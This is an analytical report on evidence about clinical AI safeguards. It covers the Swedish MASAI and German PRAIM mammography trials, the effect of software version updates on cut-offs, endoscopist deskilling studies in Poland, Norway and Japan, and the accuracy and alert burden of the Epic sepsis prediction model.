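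### Testing the procedure and not only the model

The MASAI trial compared two complete ways of reading mammograms, so its results also reflect how radiologists reacted to the model's scores, when they overrode them and what happened if the software failed. A test of the model alone would have measured only how well its scores separate cancers from healthy breasts. A procedure can work badly even with a good model, for example if radiologists recall every woman the model flags.

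Radiologists in the MASAI trial were instructed to recall extra-high-risk cases unless they were obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, the software flagged 490 as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased the group's total recalls by 35%. Hernström and colleagues see these overrides as essential to keeping false alarms low. The figures do not establish how many overrides were correct, because that depends on how many of the unrecalled women later developed interval cancers.

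Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged rate of false alarms that seeing the scores had not caused harmful automation bias. That rate covers only one direction of the bias, because a radiologist who trusts a low score too much misses a cancer without raising a false alarm. The later result on interval cancers addresses these missed cancers and limits how large the overall harm can have been.

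The danger is greatest in the single-reading group, where cancers are extremely rare. Among the first women screened with AI, radiologists found only six cancers in 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 such examinations a year would find about one cancer. People monitoring machines tend to become complacent in these conditions, as the safety driver in Tempe did. The procedure still worked, which is encouraging, but each radiologist also read high-risk cases and, depending on a die roll before each session, cases from the double-reading group. A radiologist who read only low-risk cases might do worse.

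MASAI is unusually strong evidence about a safeguard because random assignment made the groups comparable, the main outcome captured errors that nobody noticed at the time, and the trial compared the new procedure with the existing safeguard rather than with none. However, its design cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the choice between one and two readers. A hospital that adopted single reading of low-risk cases without the marks would be using a procedure that MASAI did not test.

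### One country, one system and one screening round

All the mammograms came from four sites in southwest Sweden that used one brand of machine, and radiologists at a single centre in Malmö read them. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience in breast imaging. Two of the researchers, including the principal investigator, were among the readers. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity. Swedish radiologists recall few women, about 2% in MASAI, so the effect on false alarms could differ in a country where radiologists recall more of them.

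The trial followed women through one screening round. A more sensitive procedure may find many cancers the first time because it picks up those that earlier screening missed, and the gain may then shrink. Later rounds should also show whether finding more small cancers leads to fewer advanced ones.

Radiologists' behaviour can change too. The AI group found 20% more cancers than the control group in the first analysis and 29% more in the full one. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the software and come to trust it more, but the increase could also be due to chance. If trust did grow, it could eventually become the over-reliance that Lång and colleagues warn about. The trial was not designed to measure whether radiologists lose skill at reading without AI.

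Other programmes may not get the same results. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of AI systems reading mammograms on their own. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case. The average AUC was 0.89, but the expected range in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. They concluded that each programme needs to validate a system locally before using it.

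A larger trial is under way in the UK. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the health service has started inviting women, and nearly 700,000 will take part over three years at 30 sites. The trial will test whether one specialist is enough to read most images.

### Alerts after a "normal" reading in Germany

In the German PRAIM study, the software could interrupt a radiologist who was about to clear a suspicious case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI support.

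The viewer tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal" before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% that the model scored as most suspicious. Radiologists first read these examinations without an alert. If they judged one unsuspicious, the viewer showed a warning and the location of the suspicious area, and they could accept or reject the warning. As in the cognitive forcing designs, radiologists had to commit to an answer before seeing the software's. But their first judgement was not fully independent, because they could see whether the examination carried a "normal" tag.

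The viewer showed 2,233 of these alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, though later data on interval cancers should help to show this.

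After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls did not rise. In situ cancers made up more than half of the increase, and the increase in invasive cancers alone was not statistically significant.

The adjustment matters a lot because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some read the "normal" cases with it and switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI viewer and 6.0 without it, an increase of only about 8%. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that makes the software, checked their correction in several ways and found it stable. The correction still depends on having identified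 every important difference between the groups. MASAI did not need this assumption because it used random assignment.

MASAI's 44% cut in readings may have saved a smaller share of radiologists' time, because the second readings it removed were mainly of low-risk cases, which are probably the quickest. In PRAIM, radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. MASAI did not measure reading time.

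### AI as a third reader

A more cautious arrangement keeps both radiologists and adds the software as an independent third reader. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15,356 women in Germany, using the same algorithm as MASAI, in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The two radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Any case that either radiologist found suspicious, or that the software scored 10, went to a consensus meeting.

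The software alone flagged 10 of the 115 cancers found, which raised detection by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 4.7% to 16.8%). Detection cannot fall in this design, because the software, as third reader, only adds cases to those the radiologists already selected. The increases in consensus cases, from 1,403 to 2,264, and in recalls, from 689 to 838, are therefore more informative. There were about 15 more recalls for each additional cancer.

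The software missed 13 cancers that radiologists found. Four of them were triple-negative, an aggressive type, whereas all nine invasive cancers that only the software flagged were of a type with a better prognosis. The numbers are small, but they are a reason for caution about replacing a radiologist with the software. However, MASAI, which removed a reader from most cases, found more triple-negative cancers with AI than without (16 compared with 6).

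Lehnen and colleagues describe two earlier studies with different rules for the third reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, cases above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting, as in Germany. In the other, by Ng and colleagues, a single radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged, and detection rose by 7%. That rule adds less work than a full consensus meeting, but one person can dismiss the AI's finding.

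| Arrangement | Radiologists who read each case | Role of the software | Change in cancers found | Change in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One, or two if the score is 10 | Scores before reading, marks afterwards | +29% | 44% fewer readings |
| PRAIM | Two | "Normal" tags before reading, alerts after a "normal" judgement | +17.6% | Two readings kept |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Two | Adds cases to the consensus meeting | +9.5% | 61% more consensus cases |

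The arrangements cannot be ranked by these percentages, because the studies differ in design, population and, in PRAIM's case, software. The choice depends largely on which resources a programme lacks. A programme with too few radiologists gains little from a third reader, while one that can hold more consensus meetings can add the software without removing any existing protection.

### A new version with the old cut-off

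In MASAI, a score of 10 brings a second radiologist, but the manufacturer can change what that score means whenever it updates the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. Version 1.7 is the one used in MASAI, and version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024. Two radiologists had read each examination without AI. These readings had found 737 cancers, and another 200 had appeared later as interval cancers.

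The table shows what share of each group would have a second reading under two possible cut-offs. The figures for the lower cut-off are calculated from the published distribution of scores.

| Share read twice | Cut-off 10, version 1.7 | Cut-off 10, version 2.1 | Cut-off 9, version 1.7 | Cut-off 9, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% | 21.5% | 20.5% |
| Screen-detected cancers | 87.1% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 97.3% |
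| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 58.0% |

With the cut-off fixed at 10, the update would roughly halve the number of screen-detected cancers that only one radiologist reads, from 95 to 48. It would add 642 second readings, increasing the total number of initial readings by about 0.5%. The extra work is worthwhile because in 23 of the 58 cancers that rose to a score of 10, only one of the two original radiologists had been suspicious, so a single reader could easily have missed them.

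With the new version, 81 cancers would have gained a second reading, but 35 would have lost one because they fell below the cut-off. Of those 35, 11 were screen-detected cancers and 24 were interval cancers.

The update also did not improve results for interval cancers as a group, where better reading could add most. Radiologists had already found all the screen-detected cancers without AI, so higher scores for those cancers do not mean that more cancers would be found. With a cut-off of 9, the update would reduce the share of interval cancers read twice. A better overall accuracy score therefore does not show that a programme's own procedure has improved.

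The same cut-off can select different shares of examinations in different places, even when the software version is the same. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 7.2% of examinations in MASAI, 8.0% in the German third-reader study and 10.1% in Norway. The women's ages and the brand of mammography machine differed between Sweden and Norway, and either could partly explain the gap. A programme that planned its staffing on the Swedish figure could need 40% more second readings than it expected.

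### Revalidation after an update

A screening programme cannot repeat MASAI for every new version of the software. The trial needed about 100,000 women to test its 20% margin, and its main result appeared almost five years after the first woman joined. By then, version 2.1 had been available for more than a year. In PRAIM, the manufacturer changed the underlying AI models three times in 20 months.

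A faster check is to run the old and new versions on the same stored mammograms, as Larsen and colleagues did. Lång and colleagues planned to keep the MASAI images for this purpose. The programme should use images from its own machines and include interval cancers, because screen-detected cancers alone would have made the Norwegian update look like a pure improvement. It should also examine each cancer whose score crosses the cut-off between versions. With only 100 cancers, a figure of 87% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so a small programme may need to pool its images with others.

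The programme must then either keep the cut-off and accept a different workload, or move the cut-off so that the share of cases read twice stays the same. The makers of the PRAIM software took the second approach, setting its thresholds on separate German screening data and aiming for fixed shares of "normal" tags and alerts. Fixing the share keeps staffing needs stable, but it doesn't guarantee that the same cancers get a second reading.

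Tests on stored images cannot show how radiologists will respond to new scores and marks, so monitoring has to continue after the switch. Some changes can be detected quickly. If 10% of cases normally get a second reading, 5,000 examinations are enough to detect a shift to 12%. But those examinations yield only about 25 cancers, too few to detect a 20% fall in the number found. Interval cancers take at least two years to count.

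A planted-error test could fill part of this gap. The programme would insert old mammograms with known cancers and low AI scores into the single-reading list and count how many of the cancers the radiologists find. This would measure how often they catch cancer on exams that no longer get a second reader, and it would take weeks instead of years.

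## Endoscopists in Poland after a period of working with AI

Researchers in Poland examined whether doctors who use AI get worse at working without it, a question MASAI left open. They studied colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist guides a flexible camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI system marks suspected growths on the live video.

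A doctor's unaided skill matters most obviously when the software is switched off or broken, the situation that concerned Bainbridge. It also matters while the software is running, because only the doctor's own search can find an adenoma that the software misses. Suppose the software finds 90% of adenomas and the doctor, searching independently, finds 71%. Together they miss 2.9%. If the doctor's share falls to 56% and the software's stays at 90%, they miss 4.4%, about one and a half times as many.

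### Detection without AI, before and after

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the equipment turned the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction of AI. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

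The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate (ADR):

ADR = colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer / all colonoscopies

In colonoscopies performed without AI, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Patients of doctors with a higher ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Ten years of Dutch screening data suggest that this protection lasts beyond four years (*Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*, GI & Hepatology News). The ADR is the share of all patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma, so it also depends on how many patients have one. If 40% of the Polish patients had an adenoma in both periods, the share of those patients in whom doctors found one fell from 71% to 56%.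 If fewer patients had one in the second period, the doctors' performance may have changed less than the ADR did.

The drop in detection may also have been mostly in less dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although advanced adenomas are too rare for the study to rule out a meaningful change.

### Other explanations for the decline

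The study had no comparison group of centres that never received AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the adenoma detection rate. After AI was introduced, more of the patients were men, who have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this should have raised the rate, but the patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

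Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The centres did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers list workload as a possible confounder and have no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. They also didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred, which limits any adjustment for differences between patients.

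In the second period, doctors using the software had an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 25.3%, no better than their unaided rate before it arrived. Doctors who had stopped searching actively might do worse even with the software on, but a heavier workload or lower-risk patients would also have reduced the ADR both with and without AI.

Another limitation is that the study included only 19 doctors. The ADR fell at all four centres and for most endoscopists, and Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that this consistency pointed to a genuine change in behaviour. But the size of the fall varied widely, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's fall could be due to chance. At their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the second period, and the five women account for about 26 of those.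 The ADR also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which the researchers concede may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Slow changes in skill are an unlikely explanation because, as the researchers argue, doctors this experienced would not change much in a few months. For the same reason, it is less likely that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. A change in attention or habit is more plausible. The researchers suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused when the software was off, and they cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI.

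### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

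| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI | Odds ratio, later unaided work compared with before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The Norwegian study found no clear change in unaided skill. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not one of about five percentage points. Its measure would also miss a decline limited to adenomas smaller than 5 mm. The study lasted more than three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss among the inexperienced doctors.

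Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect is temporary. They tested doctors after removing the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. This does not explain the result from Japan, where doctors also alternated between using and not using AI.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The researchers analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, and *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of endoscopists at 53. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with an adenoma detection rate of 25% or more improved, and the others stayed about the same. A dip in the first few months could be hard to see in a three-year trend, and the team included developers of the software, as the editorial *Long-term learning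 and not deskilling* notes.

The Japanese patients may also have differed between the rooms. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. They suspect that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The Japanese researchers answered in their *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference. They said the gap probably came from unmeasured differences between patients. If so, those differences also weaken the study's reassurance about doctors' skill.

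Learning with AI from the start may help endoscopists. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists after their initial training. Those trained with AI later had an adenoma detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher than those trained without it. The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so the gap could reflect differences between the doctors in each group rather than an effect of the training.

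Budzyń and colleagues asked for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order. By late 2026, no such trial appears to have reported results on unaided skill. In October, *Augmentation or erosion?* concluded that the existing evidence could not establish how large the harm from relying on AI is or how long it lasts. The Polish result is best treated as a serious warning that later studies have not confirmed.

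### Pilots, accountants and programmers

Replying to letters about their study, the Polish researchers cited an older aviation study, Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 airline pilots on an instrument approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. The study compared different pilots rather than the same pilots over time, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives a more widely quoted figure, an error rate of about 55% when automation misled pilots in simulators. This figure measures automation bias, since those pilots had the information to find the error but did not check it.

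*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and could no longer do several routine tasks when it was taken away. It also reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a coding task with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learnt, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The result is good evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill, but the trial did not test whether people lose skills they already have.

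### When a lost skill still matters

Some skills are not worth preserving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that fifteen to twenty years later they no longer need to know, because better technology lets them handle many complications without open surgery.

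The comparison is weaker for AI that gives an opinion. In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth quotes the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad, who argues that AI needs long-term human supervision because of drift. A doctor who can't find adenomas without AI would have trouble noticing that drift.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, offer a more optimistic reading. Doctors may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall, which the software can't do for them. This would be a sensible division of work, but the Polish figures give no sign that it paid off, since the ADR with AI was lower than the doctors' earlier rate without it.

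### Remedies and their cost to patients

Mori told Lenharo in June 2026 that there was no established solution to the loss of skill. The most common proposal is for doctors to work regularly with the software off, which van de Sande and colleagues recommend and the World Economic Forum compares to pilots flying without autopilot. Nobody has tested this against continuous use of AI. The Polish study is discouraging, because its doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period and their unaided ADR still fell. At a hospital in Japan where doctors rotated between rooms with and without AI, their skills remained stable, but the hospital had no group that always used AI for comparison.

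Both remedies withhold AI from some patients, and what those patients lose depends on how much AI helps their doctor. The gain was large in an early trial by Repici and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. It was small in two trials where doctors were very experienced or already had a high ADR. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* describes one of these two trials, and *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* contains an abstract of the other.

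| Trial | ADR without AI | ADR with AI | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repici and colleagues, 685 patients | 40.4% | 54.8% | 14.4 |
| Ten doctors with over 10,000 colonoscopies each, 914 patients | 32.9% | 34.5% | 1.6 (not significant) |
| Centres with a high ADR, 1,373 participants | 53.9% | 54.7% | 0.8 (not significant) |

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because doctors who use AI may do worse without it, which would lower the comparison group's adenoma detection rate (ADR). A study of US veterans' hospitals largely avoids this problem because it randomised whole facilities, and those in the comparison group did not receive the devices. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities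 with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without it. The difference between these changes is 4.9 percentage points.

At that rate, a doctor who works without AI one day in ten would find adenomas in about five fewer patients per 1,000. Suppose this practice completely prevented a six-point fall in the unaided detection rate, and the software was unavailable for 2% of colonoscopies. Preventing the fall would then let the doctor find adenomas in only about one more patient per 1,000. To make up for the rest of the lost detections, the practice would also have to make doctors better at finding adenomas that the software misses while it is running, which no study has measured.

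Pedersen and colleagues propose giving trainees and early-career doctors, who gained most in Norway, priority for AI. Experts would then keep practising unaided, with little loss to their patients. The two trials with small gains support this, but the veterans' study found similar improvements at every level of initial ADR, even above 65%. A hospital would need to measure how much AI helps its own experts before withholding it from their patients.

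In *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) suggest simulated cases in which the doctor and the AI disagree, which they prefer to keeping AI away from trainees. Simulation takes staff time but does not withhold AI assistance from patients. The Polish researchers mention cognitive forcing, which helped people reject wrong suggestions in the meal experiment. Neither method has been shown to preserve doctors' ability to detect lesions without AI in real colonoscopies.

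The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends that doctors have basic competence in standard endoscopy before they use AI, and that hospitals monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate (ADR) before, during and after the introduction of AI. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues present these recommendations as expert opinion in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, because they found no prospective studies on which to grade the evidence. Van de Sande and colleagues add that hospitals should record results with and without AI separately. Without separate records, a high overall ADR could hide a decline in unaided skill.

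Tracking individual doctors is difficult because detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power takes about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period, and the Polish doctors averaged 76 across both. A department could pool its doctors' results, but if AI helped as much as it did in the veterans' study, 820 colonoscopies without it would find adenomas in about 40 fewer patients. A planted-error test on recorded videos with known adenomas would avoid that loss. It would measure how well doctors recognise a growth on the screen, but not how thoroughly they move the camera to bring it into view.

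## A hospital sepsis alert and its monitoring after deployment

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but early sepsis is hard to tell from milder illness. Many hospitals therefore use software that recalculates each patient's risk every few minutes and alerts staff when the risk is high.

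The alert is a safeguard against clinicians' oversights, but it may become less accurate as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Someone therefore has to keep checking its accuracy after the hospital installs it. As with the Polish endoscopists, there are often too few cases to detect a decline quickly. Clinicians also treat the patients the model flags, which changes the outcomes the hospital needs to judge the model.

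### From the score to the treatment

The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts about the patient into a risk score. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) lists demographics, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures as the model's inputs.

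Several steps separate the score from any benefit to the patient:

1. Nurses, laboratories and bedside monitors add data to the patient's record.
2. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100, typically every 15 minutes.
3. If the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen, the software shows an alert.
4. A nurse or doctor reads the alert, examines the patient and decides whether sepsis is likely.
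5. If it is, the doctor orders tests, antibiotics and fluids.

The alert helps only if all five steps work and treatment starts sooner than it would have without the alert. Duke University's hospital addressed the fourth step with a one-page fact sheet about its own model, Sepsis Watch. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) reproduces the sheet, which warns clinicians that the score is not a diagnosis and should not guide treatment by itself. The sheet also tells hospitals to test the model on their own patients before using it.

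### The 2021 validation at Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's model before outside researchers tested it thoroughly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. The hospital used a threshold score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

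| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and left 83% of the other hospitalisations unflagged (its specificity). Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic's information sheet listed at least 0.76.

The number of flagged cases that clinicians had overlooked matters more for safety. Only 183 of the flagged patients, or one in 38 flagged hospitalisations, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation reports that about 60% of the sepsis patients whom the model missed still received antibiotics in time, which leaves roughly 680 who were neither flagged nor treated in time. The model therefore flagged only about a fifth of the patients whom an alert could have helped most.

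Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. A low threshold does have that effect, but the AUC covers all thresholds, so the choice of 6 can't explain an AUC of 0.63. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. The two results are compatible, because a model with a modest AUC could have such an effect if staff responded well to it.

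The dispute was partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the clinician's first intervention, such as an order for antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, said that Epic's definition was imprecise, though its analysis was not wrong (Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A model trained on such a definition learns to recognise sepsis when clinicians recognise it, so it can score well without giving them new information.

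*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered by progressively removing the later predictions from data on 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
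| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, and the model used some of those orders as inputs. Some of the fall in AUC is unavoidable because less is known about a patient earlier in the stay, but a model with an AUC of 0.47 cannot usefully rank patients before clinicians suspect sepsis.

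### Why most alerts are wrong

The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value, or PPV. It depends on the base rate of sepsis as well as on the model:

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

With a base rate of 7%, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%:

PPV = (0.07 × 0.33) / (0.07 × 0.33 + 0.93 × 0.17) = 0.0231 / 0.1812 = 12.7%

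Out of 1,000 patients, 70 have sepsis and the model flags 23 of them. It also flags 158 of the 930 without sepsis, so about one alert in eight is correct. On a ward where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, about one in 26 of the same model's alerts would be correct. Epic would have had to raise the specificity from 83% to 97.5% to make half the alerts correct at the original base rate and sensitivity.

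This calculation counts each patient once, but the model scores each patient up to 96 times a day. If clinicians at Michigan had re-examined a patient every time the score exceeded the threshold, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

Rare conditions make the problem worse. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of Epic's pediatric model on 166,943 emergency visits in New York, only 189 of which involved sepsis. The model identified 68 of these cases (36%), and only 3% of its alerts were correct, which means it produced about 2,200 false alarms. Among Black children with sepsis, it identified only 22%. When the model gave no alert, it was right more than 99% of the time, but software that never gave an alert would have done as well, because almost no child had sepsis.

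Alert fatigue is the decline in a clinician's attention to alerts after many false or unnecessary ones. It resembles approval fatigue, except that a clinician can simply ignore an alert, without having to approve anything. Its effect on safety is multiplicative:

share of sepsis cases acted on = sensitivity × share of alerts that staff act on

Suppose a hospital lowers its alert threshold, which raises the model's sensitivity from 33% to 50% but greatly increases false alarms. If staff used to act on 90% of correct alerts and now act on 50%, the share of sepsis cases they act on falls from 30% to 25%. The hospital would not notice from sensitivity alone that the safeguard had become worse, so it also has to record how staff respond to alerts.

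### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and tests both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. It compares the versions at the thresholds where each flags 60% of sepsis cases.

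| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC, version 2 | Threshold needed | PPV | Sepsis patients without a reliable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV from 7% to 14%. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis, version 2 kept most of its accuracy (AUC 0.80 to 0.90), an improvement on the near-random result that Kamran and colleagues found for version 1.

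The last column of the table shows a gap that the AUC does not reflect. Epic considers the score unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. If we count these patients as missed, the threshold that flagged 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan flagged about 42% of all cases. A hospital could narrow the gap by drawing blood sooner, without changing the model.

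The thresholds also differ greatly. Michigan would flag far fewer than 60% of cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. Version 1's performance had also varied, and was worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled data on 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between its results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what one hospital should expect.

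*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found that version 2's measured performance can depend on whether it is evaluated per patient or per prediction. The study covered 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, where the model ran silently and had not been tuned on local patients. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one. Checking every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every correct one.

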